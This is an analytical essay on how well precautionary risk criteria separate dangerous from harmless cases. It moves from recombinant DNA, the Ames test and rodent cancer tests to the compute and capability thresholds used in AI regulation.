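Recombinant DNA came to be seen as less dangerous than scientists first feared. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread tumour genes among people, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and on inserting DNA from animal viruses. The scientists acknowledged that they were worried about potential risks, not demonstrated ones.

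The full pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar with a few lawyers and journalists, and agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger. The physical precautions ranged from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms with airlocks, and the biological precaution was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the scheme into detailed rules for the laboratories it funded.

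Most of the evidence that changed the assessment of the risk came after the work had resumed. Volunteers swallowed K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and it disappeared from their guts within days. In 1977 infectious disease specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting foreign DNA wouldn't make K-12 cause epidemics. That year biologists also discovered that stretches of non-coding DNA interrupt most animal genes. Bacteria can't remove these stretches, so many animal genes wouldn't work in bacteria.

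Then a team at the NIH ran an experiment close to the feared one in a high-containment laboratory. The researchers inserted DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice. Mice that ate the bacteria didn't become infected, and the inserted DNA proved far less infectious than the virus. The NIH relaxed its rules substantially from January 1979, four and a half years after the letter, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most routine experiments. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by *E. coli*.

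The rules for K-12 seem to fit Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false positive, since an authority restricted the work and scientists are now highly confident that it didn't pose the suspected danger. Yet laboratory research on recombinant DNA isn't among the 88 cases, so the critics' books evidently left out at least one good example. But recombinant DNA is too broad a category for a single verdict, because part of the 1974 warning still stands. The NIH continues to require special approval for cloning the genes of the deadliest toxins and for making dangerous germs resistant to drugs that doctors need.

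*Science Versus Presumption in Assessing Risk* (2011), from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an opponent of regulation, calls the oversight of recombinant DNA in farming and food a "vivid example" of how precaution can weaken science, health and innovation. The K-12 experiments can't establish that, because they used a feeble bacterium in a laboratory, whereas a crop spreads its pollen across fields. The argument about crops needs evidence from crops, such as the National Academies' review.

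The biologists' experience partly confirms Hanson's complaint that people learn little during a pause. The seven-month pause produced a plan for working safely, while the decisive experiments came later. But the researchers used that plan to contain the mouse experiment, which in a few months settled a question they had not been able to settle by argument. Rowland and Molina could not run a contained test of how CFCs affect the atmosphere.

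## How well do tests for cancer-causing chemicals separate harmful from harmless?

Laboratory experiments are easier to run on bacteria and rats than on the atmosphere, and researchers have used these organisms to test more than a thousand chemicals that were suspected of causing cancer or were in wide use. We can therefore evaluate cancer tests on hundreds of cases instead of a handful.

Bruce Ames, a biochemist at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the best-known quick test in the early 1970s. The Ames test uses strains of *Salmonella* that cannot make histidine, an amino acid they need to grow, because of a faulty gene. A researcher spreads the bacteria on a dish with very little histidine and adds the chemical, usually with an extract of rat liver, because the liver converts some harmless substances into ones that damage DNA. Only bacteria in which a mutation has repaired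 the faulty gene can form colonies. If there are clearly more colonies than on a dish without the chemical, the chemical causes mutations and might therefore cause cancer. The test takes about two days and originally cost a few hundred dollars.

The slow test uses rodents. *Carcinogenicity Tests and Interspecies Concordance* (Lin, Gold and Freedman, 1995) describes the standard American version, which uses both rats and mice. For each sex of each species, 50 animals receive the maximum tolerated dose, which is roughly the largest dose that slows their weight gain by no more than 10% and doesn't poison them outright. Another 50 receive half that dose, and 50 receive none. After two years, pathologists look for tumours.

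Such high doses make up for the small groups. If a chemical gave cancer to one animal in 1,000, a group of 50 would have about a 95% chance of showing no extra tumours. The National Academies' *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) says the maximum tolerated dose is the most likely to cause tumours, but that its effects may not be relevant to the much smaller amounts people are exposed to in daily life.

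### The comparison chemicals get harder

Early results for the Ames test were excellent. In *Detection of Carcinogens as Mutagens in the Salmonella/Microsome Test*, McCann, Choi and colleagues (1975) tried it on about 300 chemicals. It was positive for 156 of 174 carcinogens, or 90%, and for few of the non-carcinogens. If "few" means one in ten, the likelihood ratio of a positive result was about 9.

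*Statistical analysis of Salmonella test data* (McCann, Gold and colleagues, 1988) compared the Ames test in bacteria with cancer tests in rodents for 48 chemicals. Both tests used the same batches of each chemical. The Ames test was positive for 21 of the 23 clear rodent carcinogens, a sensitivity of 91%. But it was also positive for 16 of the other 25 chemicals, so its specificity was 36%. The likelihood ratio was 0.91/0.64, or about 1.4. If a tenth of all chemicals cause cancer, a positive result raises the probability that a particular chemical does from 10% to 14%.

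Sensitivity hardly changed between 1975 and 1988, so the results for carcinogens alone would not have shown a problem. Specificity probably fell partly because the harmless chemicals used for comparison were different. The 1975 set reportedly included 46 common biochemicals that scientists knew or presumed to be harmless. The 1988 set came from a government programme that picked most of its chemicals because they were suspected of causing cancer. These were hard negatives, meaning harmless cases that resemble dangerous ones.

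Adding obviously harmless items to a test set can greatly improve the score, as adding inventions like the zip fastener did for the open letter's questions. If we added 100 ordinary biochemicals to the 1988 set and none of them caused mutations, the test would flag 16 of 125 harmless chemicals instead of 16 of 25. Its specificity would rise from 36% to 87% and its likelihood ratio from 1.4 to about 7. Which figures are right depends on what the test will screen. The higher ones may be fair for a mixture of sugars, vitamins and industrial dyes, but a regulator who wants to know which of the dyes are dangerous needs the lower ones.

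The comparison chemicals are only part of the explanation. McCann and colleagues also gave chemicals many chances to test positive, since a significant result could come from any of the 20 combinations of five bacterial strains and four liver extracts. They also counted eight chemicals with suggestive evidence of cancer in rodents as non-carcinogens. Their paper gives enough data to see how changing either choice affects the results.

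| What counts as a positive Ames test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio | Likelihood ratio if suggestive evidence counts as cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A significant result among the 20 combinations | 91% | 36% | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| At least a doubling of colonies (47 chemicals) | 77% | 56% | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| A significant result with the best single combination | 87% | 64% | 2.4 | 4.8 |

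The bottom row probably overstates how well the test works, because the researchers tried many combinations on the same 48 chemicals and chose the best. Still, nearly the same data can give a likelihood ratio of 1.4 or 4.8, depending on two decisions that a summary of the results could easily omit.

Sensitivity can also look too high if researchers choose chemicals for their similarity to known mutagens, as McCann and colleagues warned in 1988. In a later comparison of 465 chemicals, Gold, Slone and Ames (1998), in *What Do Animal Cancer Tests Tell Us About Human Cancer Risk?*, found that the Ames test was positive for 165 of 292 rodent carcinogens and 43 of 173 non-carcinogens, which gives a sensitivity of 57%, a specificity of 75% and a likelihood ratio of 2.3. Many of the carcinogens it missed seem to cause cancer by some route other than mutation. *An evaluation of 6 short-term tests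 for detecting organic chemical carcinogens* had warned in 1978 that a test's overall accuracy might not apply to every class of chemical.

Regulators still use the Ames test as a first screen, which is reasonable because the test is cheap and a positive result is some evidence of danger. Negative results are harder to use. According to *The Salmonella Mutagenicity Assay*, a review of the test's history, there is no reliable way to tell which of the chemicals that pass it might still cause cancer.

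### When half of all chemicals test positive

The rodent test, which has so far been the standard for judging the other tests, has a similar problem with positive results. In Gold and colleagues' database of more than 5,000 animal experiments on 1,298 chemicals, about half the chemicals tested in rats or mice caused tumours in at least one experiment. Among those tested in both species, the share was 57% for natural chemicals and 59% for synthetic ones. Of 28 chemicals found in roasted coffee, 19 were positive. Among medicines with results in a standard American drug reference, 49% were positive, although drug companies usually try to avoid chemicals that cause mutations.

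Ames and Lois Gold, who ran the database, blame the dose. A near-toxic dose repeatedly kills cells, and the surrounding cells divide to replace them. Even in a healthy rat, normal metabolism leaves about a million damaged spots in each cell's DNA. If a cell divides before repairing a damaged spot, the damage can become a permanent mutation. More division therefore causes more mutations and more cancer, even if the chemical doesn't damage DNA itself. At a dose too low to kill cells, this effect might disappear.

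There is some direct evidence for this. When researchers tested 15 chemicals at the doses used in cancer tests, cell division rose in the affected tissue for all nine that caused tumours and for none of the other six. In experiments with two doses, about half the tumour sites showed a significant increase in tumours at the maximum dose but not at half that dose. The second finding is weaker evidence, because a smaller dose of any carcinogen should cause fewer tumours, and a smaller increase is easy to miss with 50 animals.

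If high doses can make almost any chemical cause cancer in rodents, testing more animals won't help separate harmful chemicals from harmless ones. *New views on the hypothesis of respiratory cancer risk*, a review of nickel and cancer, reports an estimate by the statistician David Gaylor that about 92% of chemicals would test positive with some 200 animals per group. Larger groups would let researchers detect smaller effects, but would also bring the test closer to flagging every chemical.

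Counting a chemical as positive if it tests positive in any group of animals has the same tendency. *Nomination of the National Toxicology Program Rodent Bioassay for ICCVAM Review*, a petition for a US government committee to check the test's accuracy, looked at male and female rats and mice separately. On average, 39% of chemicals were positive in a single group, but 68% were positive in at least one of the four. If the groups' results had been independent, that second figure would have been about 86%, so the groups agree to some extent, but testing more of them still adds positives.

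Defenders reply that even if half of tested chemicals are positive, it doesn't follow that half of all chemicals would be, because cancer tests are expensive and researchers prefer to test chemicals they already suspect. Staff of the government programme reviewed 379 tested chemicals and judged that two-thirds had been chosen at least partly because they were suspected of causing cancer. Of those, 68% were positive, compared with 21% of the rest.

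Gold and colleagues doubt that anyone could pick carcinogens so well. About half the tested chemicals don't cause mutations, which is odd if people were choosing likely carcinogens. In 1990, experts tried to predict the results of 40 rodent tests and were right between 49% and 75% of the time. A computer model predicted that 46% of 140 randomly chosen chemicals would test positive. But the model was trained on results from the same kinds of tests and chemicals, so its prediction isn't independent evidence about other chemicals.

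The staff's figures imply that suspicion alone had a sensitivity of about 87% and a specificity of 55% as a test for rodent carcinogens. Its likelihood ratio would be about 1.9, compared with 1.4 for the Ames test in 1988. Hindsight may have inflated these figures, because the staff classified the chemicals after the results were in. It could also explain why their classification was more accurate than any of the experts' on 27 chemicals that also appeared in the 1990 exercise.

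A 1969 study found a much lower rate, with only 11 carcinogens among 119 chemicals, mostly common pesticides. But it used only mice, 18 to a group, and stopped after 18 months. Other researchers later retested 34 of the chemicals that hadn't been positive and found that 16 caused cancer. Testing a random sample of chemicals would settle the argument directly, but nobody had done that when Gold and colleagues wrote. Neither the 50% nor the 21% for unsuspected chemicals comes from a random sample, though the 21% is probably a better guide to chemicals in general.

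Some of the test's supporters think it misses too much. Huff, Jacobson and Davis (2008), in *The Limits of Two-Year Bioassay Exposure Regimens for Identifying Chemical Carcinogens*, call animal tests valid predictors of human hazards and want to expose the animals from before birth until about 30 months of age, to catch harm from early exposure and cancers that take a long time to develop. But according to *Moving Forward in Human Cancer Risk Assessment*, most known human carcinogens cause rodent tumours within 12 months, while many tumours in rodent tests appear only after 18 to 24 months. If so, a longer test would mostly add the kind of positive results least likely to matter for people. Starting before birth is easier to defend, because the standard test leaves out exposure at that age.

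### From rodents to people

The rodent test gives fairly consistent results. Gold and colleagues made 166 comparisons of near-identical experiments, and in 84% of them the experiments agreed on whether a chemical caused tumours. But regulators want to know whether a chemical causes cancer in people, and they can't deliberately expose people to find out.

Predicting from mice to rats should be easier. Lin and colleagues compared results for 297 chemicals in female mice and female rats, and the results matched for 76% of them. Their figures imply that a positive result in mice was about 3.3 times as common among chemicals that were positive in rats as among the others. That is a modest ratio for two small rodents in nearly identical experiments. Their simulations show that the true rate of agreement could be anywhere between 20% and 100%. Random error can make the results differ for a chemical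 that affects both species, but it can also make them match for a chemical that affects only one, if the experiment misses the effect.

Researchers can check animal tests against the chemicals known to cause cancer in people. Gold, Manley and Ames (1992), in *Extrapolation of Carcinogenicity Between Species*, found that 13 of 17 human carcinogens tested positive in rats and 12 of 16 in mice. Arsenic was negative in both. It was also hard to show in rodents that tobacco smoke causes cancer. Wilhelm Hueper, who wrote the first textbook on occupational cancer, long refused to believe that tobacco caused cancer in people, partly because he couldn't produce tumours with it in animals.

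These figures estimate sensitivity. Gold, Manley and Ames point out that even if most human carcinogens cause cancer in rodents, it doesn't follow that most rodent carcinogens cause cancer in people. Testing whether they do would also require chemicals known to be harmless to humans, and hardly any have been confirmed.

Ennever and Lave (2003), in *Implications of the lack of accuracy of the lifetime rodent bioassay*, tried to estimate the test's accuracy under two rules. If a positive result in any sex and species counts, the test catches 9 of 10 known human carcinogens, but it also flags 22% of all chemicals, which they call implausible. If a chemical has to be positive in both rats and mice, the test catches only 3 of 6. Both results are very uncertain because there are so few cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the second is 12% to 88%.

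"Implausible" is a judgement about how many chemicals cause cancer in people, which nobody has measured. If only a small share do, then nearly all the flagged chemicals are false positives, and the share of all chemicals that test positive is roughly the false-positive rate. With Ennever and Lave's 22%, the likelihood ratio under the first rule is about 4, meaning that a positive result multiplies the odds that a chemical is dangerous by about 4. If half of all chemicals would test positive, as Gold and Ames suspect, the ratio is about 1.8. The gap between these ratios comes from the dispute over how researchers choose which chemicals to test.

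### Is the test worth its price?

A weak test can still be worth running if it is cheap and improves decisions. A value-of-information model compares the cost of testing, including the errors that remain, with the cost of the best decision one could make without the test. In the symbols of the cost-ratio rule, *p* is now the share of chemicals that cause cancer, *H* the loss from an unrestricted carcinogen and *C* the cost of restricting a harmless chemical. The new term, *K*, is the price of the test, including any cost of waiting for the result. The test is worth running when

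$$K + p(1-\text{sensitivity})H + (1-p)(1-\text{specificity})C < \min\{pH,\ (1-p)C\}.$$

The left side is the price of the test plus the losses from the carcinogens it misses and the harmless chemicals it flags. The right side is the loss from permitting every chemical or the loss from restricting every chemical, whichever is smaller.

Suppose a missed carcinogen costs $10 million and a needless restriction costs $1 million. Both figures are invented. The table gives the average loss per chemical, excluding the price of the test, for the Ames test with its 1988 accuracy and for a better test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

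| Share of carcinogens | Permit all | Restrict all | Follow the Ames test | Follow the better test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100,000 | $990,000 | $642,000 | $109,000 |
| 10% | $1,000,000 | $900,000 | $663,000 | $190,000 |
| 50% | $5,000,000 | $500,000 | $755,000 | $550,000 |

In the top and bottom rows, regulators would do better to ignore both tests, even if the tests were free. Carcinogens are so rare in the top row that restricting the harmless chemicals a test flags costs more than catching the carcinogens saves. In the bottom row, they are so common that the ones a test misses cost more than regulators save by leaving the cleared harmless chemicals unrestricted. Tests are most useful in the middle row, where the two blanket policies cost about the same. There the Ames test saves $237,000 per chemical and costs a few hundred dollars. A rodent study priced at $1 million wouldn't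 be worth running even if it never made a mistake, because no test could save more than $900,000.

Critics of the rodent test used this kind of reasoning in the late 1980s to argue that it isn't cost-effective for most chemicals. The argument is strongest for chemicals that few people encounter. For a food additive that millions of people eat and manufacturers badly want to sell, both *H* and *C* could be in the billions, and the price of a rodent study would hardly matter. But the test would still have to be accurate enough to change the decision, and nobody knows the rodent test's specificity, which the formula requires.

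### Hard negatives for technologies

Anyone grading a criterion for pausing AI can easily apply some of these lessons. The harmless cases in the reference set should be ones that once frightened well-informed people, such as food irradiation or recombinant DNA in the K-12 strain of E. coli. Classifying the zip fastener as harmless is little evidence that a criterion works, just as a negative result for sugar is little evidence that the Ames test works. The dangerous cases should also be varied, because if they were all weapons, a criterion that identifies only weapons would appear to identify dangerous technologies in general.

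Both error rates should be reported with the counts behind them. *Clarification of some aspects related to genotoxicity assessment*, a review for European food regulators, includes a follow-up test in genetically modified rodents for chemicals that fail the Ames test. The follow-up test was positive for 67 of 76 carcinogens, and its specificity was 100%, based on a single non-carcinogen. The 95% confidence interval for that specificity runs from about 3% to 100%. If a report on an AI criterion gave only percentages, it could hide a similarly small sample.

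A set of cases like the toxicologists' would be much harder to assemble for technologies. Gold and colleagues could evaluate the Ames test on 465 chemicals because all of them had gone through roughly the same kind of experiment, and a tumour looks much the same whichever chemical caused it. There are fewer comparable cases among technologies, and their outcomes are less clear.

Ennever and Lave wanted to move money from screening more chemicals to checking the screening tests, and to fund more research on which chemicals do and don't cause cancer in people. This research matters because, after decades of rodent tests, toxicologists still have too few confirmed harmless chemicals to measure those tests' specificity for humans.

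## Do training-compute thresholds pick out the dangerous AI models?

Regulators use training compute as a first test for AI models, much as they use the Ames test for chemicals. They look more closely at any model whose training took more than a set number of operations. A model's operation count is easier to obtain than an Ames test result, but it is a less direct indicator of harm.

During training, a computer adjusts a model's parameters again and again while it processes text in short pieces called tokens. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, explain how to estimate the total. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and calculating how to improve the parameters takes about four more. With *N* parameters and *D* tokens, the training compute is therefore

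$$C \approx 6ND.$$

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (4.05\times10^{11}) \times (1.56\times10^{13}) \approx 3.8\times10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

A more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues gives 4.06 × 10<sup>25</sup>, about 6% more. The hardware is another check on the estimate. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. At 40% of peak, the middle of the usual range, those chips would need 67 days, which is within the two to four months that large training runs typically take.

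*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of compute thresholds (Heim also co-wrote the European study). Developers have to plan and pay for compute in advance, so they know the figure before training starts. A cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design. Training cost rises with compute, from roughly $7 million for 10<sup>25</sup> operations to $70 million for 10<sup>26</sup> by the paper's 2024 estimate, so a threshold spares most small developers. A developer also can't easily reduce compute without weakening the model, but it might be able to lower the model's score on a particular benchmark without doing so.

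Hardware-based and parameter-based estimates of a model's training compute can differ by a factor of two, which matters for models near a threshold. People also disagree about what to count. The EU's AI Act includes fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) and the generation of artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because fine-tuning usually adds about 1% and other companies may fine-tune the same model many times.

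### What a flag triggers

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10<sup>23</sup> (a guideline) | Basic documentation duties |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10<sup>25</sup> | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Publish safety information and report serious incidents; companies with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |
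| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10<sup>26</sup>, with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> | Monitoring above the lower threshold, a ban above the higher one |

None of the laws in the table orders a pause when a model crosses the compute threshold. The European rules have the most force. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to models, require corrective measures, and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). But crossing the threshold only places duties on the developer, which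 the Commission can use these powers to enforce. A developer can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its compute, according to another law firm, Steptoe, but the duties remain if the Commission disagrees.

A false positive under these laws therefore means paperwork, testing and security work for a developer. By the cost-ratio rule, such a small *C* justifies flagging a model even when the odds of danger are low. The proposed treaty uses the same measurement to ban training, which makes *C* much larger. It would have banned the training of all 19 notable models above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP that developers had released by the end of 2023. The proposal accepts this larger *C* because it puts *H* at human extinction, but its threshold needs a far better argument than California's does.

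### How many models each threshold flags

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, lists 33 publicly disclosed models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the latest from mid-2025. It believes another 22 fall below that threshold but can't rule out that they exceed it. The first known model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, and by April there were two.

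Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 77 models above 10<sup>25</sup> by the end of 2026 and 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306 for 2028. The medians for models above 10<sup>26</sup> are 24 and 81 for the same dates. These forecasts assume that the compute available for AI will grow about fourfold each year, and that developers will divide it between large and small models much as they did from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a different method and forecasts about 30 models above 10<sup>26</sup> by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its slow-growth and fast-growth scenarios give 61 and 528 for 2030.

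Kumar and Manning's intervals contain every actual count from 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because they fitted their model to data that included those years. The 2024 count is a better test because they left that year out of the fit. They estimated 23 AI models above 10<sup>25</sup> by the end of 2024, and the actual count was 24, though they had supplied the size of the year's largest AI model themselves.

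Developers are releasing more models of every size, so the number above the line can rise without the criterion getting worse. The share of models above the line is more informative. The next table divides the number of new models above 10<sup>25</sup>, derived from Kumar and Manning's medians, by Epoch AI's figures for new "notable" models, which are widely used, highly cited, expensive or otherwise important. The figures for 2023 are actual counts. The rest are rough because they combine two forecasts.

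| Year | New notable models | Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Share flagged | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44 | 4 | 9% | 11 |
| 2025 | 61 | 22 | 36% | 2.8 |
| 2026 | 72 | 32 | 44% | 2.3 |
| 2028 | 100 | 48 | 48% | 2.1 |

The last column assumes that the threshold catches every dangerous model. The likelihood ratio is then one divided by the share of benign models flagged, which is close to the share of all models flagged if dangerous ones are rare. So by 2028 a flag could at best double the odds that a model is dangerous. At 10<sup>26</sup>, the share flagged rises from about 11% in 2025 to 34% in 2028. Raising the European threshold to 10<sup>26</sup>, as Erben and colleagues recommend, would therefore delay the problem by about three years.

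These ratios depend on the comparison group, as they did for chemicals. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and only about 30 of them exceeded 10<sup>25</sup>. Among those 324, the highest possible ratio is about 11. Most of the additional models are small and, like the zip fastener, would have worried few people.

Flagging more models would be fine if those models were dangerous. We can't estimate the threshold's sensitivity, because no model on Epoch AI's list has caused a catastrophe and we know of no confirmed dangerous model that the threshold caught or missed. Specificity is a little easier to judge. The list includes GPT-4 and Inflection-2, both from 2023, and Erben and colleagues think the European threshold catches older models that probably pose no systemic risk. If they are right, many of the 33 flagged models are false positives.

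France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The AI Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when technology makes that necessary. The Commission had not committed to a change by April 2026, when Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would exceed the threshold within months.

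### Capable models below the line

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and she called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a large model from 2023 that Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. By the 6*ND* formula, Llama 3 8B used about a fifth as much training compute.

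Better training methods explain much of that difference. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching the language ability of a model that needed 10<sup>25</sup> operations in early 2023 would have taken about 10<sup>24</sup> by mid-2025.

Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that the small model's own training compute is then a weaker guide to what it can do, because it keeps much of the large model's ability. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, small models from 2025 that reason at length before answering, probably fall below 10<sup>25</sup>. Both are much better at mathematics and programming than GPT-4, which is above that level at about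 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The AI Act counts the compute used to generate artificial training data, so its total may include part of the compute behind a distilled model.

A model can also do more if it uses more compute when people run it, by reasoning for longer or trying a problem many times. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training if the model has to answer at once, but perhaps only 10<sup>24</sup> if it can make repeated attempts. Those numbers are illustrative, but neither the European threshold nor the American executive order of 2023 (since revoked) counted compute at the time of use. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends adding it to the total. That would make the measure more accurate but much less appealing, because nobody knows before training how long users will let a model reason.

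Biological models are the hardest case for compute thresholds. Epoch AI searched for any above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and found none. The Arc Institute used about 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train Evo 2, a 2025 DNA model (40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion training tokens). Later that year, researchers used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked. They were harmless to people, but the ability to design a working virus is relevant to biological weapons. Lowering the European threshold might not catch such a model, because the threshold applies to general-purpose models, and the usual sign of one, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, is that it generates language, images or video. The revoked American order dealt with this problem by setting a separate threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for models trained mainly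 on biological sequences.

Governor Gavin Newsom of California used a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Newsom wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill could give people "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks, so he expected false positives as well as false negatives. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and report information, and a crude threshold is less objectionable when it triggers lighter duties, which helps reconcile the two decisions.

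These examples show that capable models can fall below a threshold, but a capable model is not necessarily a dangerous one. How much these omissions matter depends on what the threshold is for. Erben and colleagues distinguish between learning what abilities are coming and catching every model that has a given ability. A new ability will often appear first in one of the largest training runs, so a high threshold can serve the first purpose well. It will miss the models that reach the same ability with less compute two years later. Regulators may know what to look for by then, but that won't help much if anyone can download those models.

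### Two tests in a row

Heim and Koessler accept most of this. They describe a chain in which compute correlates imperfectly with a model's prediction error, that error with its abilities, and its abilities with risk. If every correlation were 0.8 and the links failed independently, compute would correlate with risk at only 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.5. They therefore want compute to trigger only light requirements, such as notification and testing, and would base decisions about safeguards on capability thresholds. They object that Hooker criticizes compute thresholds as if regulators used them alone.

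Suppose regulators flag a model only if it fails both tests. Let *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> be the tests' sensitivities and *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> their false-positive rates. If their errors are independent, then for the two tests together

$$\text{sensitivity}=s_1s_2, \qquad \text{false-positive rate}=f_1f_2, \qquad LR_+=\frac{s_1}{f_1}\times\frac{s_2}{f_2}.$$

The table applies this to 1,000 models, 10 of them dangerous. Both tests have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, except in the last row, where the lower compute threshold has 99% sensitivity and 59% specificity. All these figures are invented.

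| Procedure | Models that need the second test | Dangerous flagged (of 10) | Benign flagged (of 990) | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | None | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| Both tests, independent errors | 108 | 8.1 | 9.9 | 45% |
| Both tests, second repeats half of the false positives | 108 | 8.1 | 49.5 | 14% |
| Both tests, identical errors | 108 | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| Lower compute threshold, then second test, independent errors | about 410 | 8.9 | about 40 | 18% |

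Two mediocre tests with independent errors combine into a good one, raising the likelihood ratio from 9 to 81, but together they miss about one more dangerous model per 1,000 models tested. If the second test repeats half of the first one's false positives, the combined ratio drops to about 16. If the errors are identical, the second test adds no information. Shared misses do less damage than shared false positives, because missing the same dangerous model twice doesn't increase the number missed. The tests therefore catch 9 dangerous models in the row with identical errors and only 8.1 in the row with independent errors.

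A second test of general ability would probably flag the same large, harmless models as a compute threshold. Epoch AI can estimate undisclosed training compute from a model's scores on general benchmarks. When it checked this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, while compute varied about fiftyfold among those models. General benchmark scores therefore add little information beyond training compute. A second test is worth adding only if it measures something that large, harmless models lack.

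The second test also can't identify a dangerous model that falls below the first threshold. The first threshold should therefore be low, as in the last row, but evaluators then have to examine about four times as many models. Erben and colleagues worry about that workload and want regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The AI Act partly addresses the problem of missed models by letting the Commission classify a model as a systemic risk even if its compute is below the threshold, but somebody has to notice the model first.

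### Distance from the frontier and company revenue

Kumar and Manning consider a threshold that moves with the technology, flagging every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest one so far. Their median forecast is that this would catch 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, while the number above any fixed threshold would keep rising. If 100 new notable models appear in 2028, the moving threshold's highest possible likelihood ratio would be about 6.7, compared with 2.1 for the fixed European threshold.

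The steady workload would suit a regulator with a fixed staff. But the rule would flag about 15 models a year and clear the rest, regardless of how many were dangerous. One enormous training run could also exempt other models from scrutiny. Epoch AI puts Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so after its release the threshold would have jumped to a tenth of that, 4.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. New models trained with about as much compute as GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have fallen below it without being any safer. Erben and colleagues suggest following the trend across several leading models, which would make such jumps smaller. Kumar and Manning note that the choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends partly on whether risk comes from a model's absolute scale or from its lead over other models. A model that can help make a pathogen is dangerous whatever other models can do, while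 one that can find software flaws is less dangerous if defenders have equally good models and can fix the flaws first.

Brundage and colleagues instead define frontier AI by performance, counting any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the state of the art. This definition would cover a distilled model that performs well despite its low training compute, but regulators would lose the early warning that a compute threshold gives, because someone has to measure performance first. They also want auditors to examine whole companies, because a model can do harm inside a company even if it is never released.

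The $500 million revenue thresholds in California and New York pick out companies that can afford a compliance department, but revenue is weak evidence of how dangerous a company's models are. Like other requirements to pass two tests, requiring high revenue as well as high compute produces fewer false positives and more misses. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by a former chief scientist of OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without a product to sell. If it trained a model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, California's law would impose its basic duties on the company but would not require it to publish a safety framework.

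## What evidence triggers AI companies' capability thresholds?

A compute threshold identifies models for closer examination, and a capability threshold is supposed to determine what happens to them next. California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework, but each company chooses its own thresholds. The most important thresholds at present are in documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

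### From an imagined harm to a safeguard

Each company starts by imagining how an AI model could contribute to a disaster. Its staff work out what the model would need to be able to do, look for evidence of that ability, and decide which safeguards a model with that ability needs. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds "Critical Capability Levels". Each is the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm in one of the ways Google's staff foresee.

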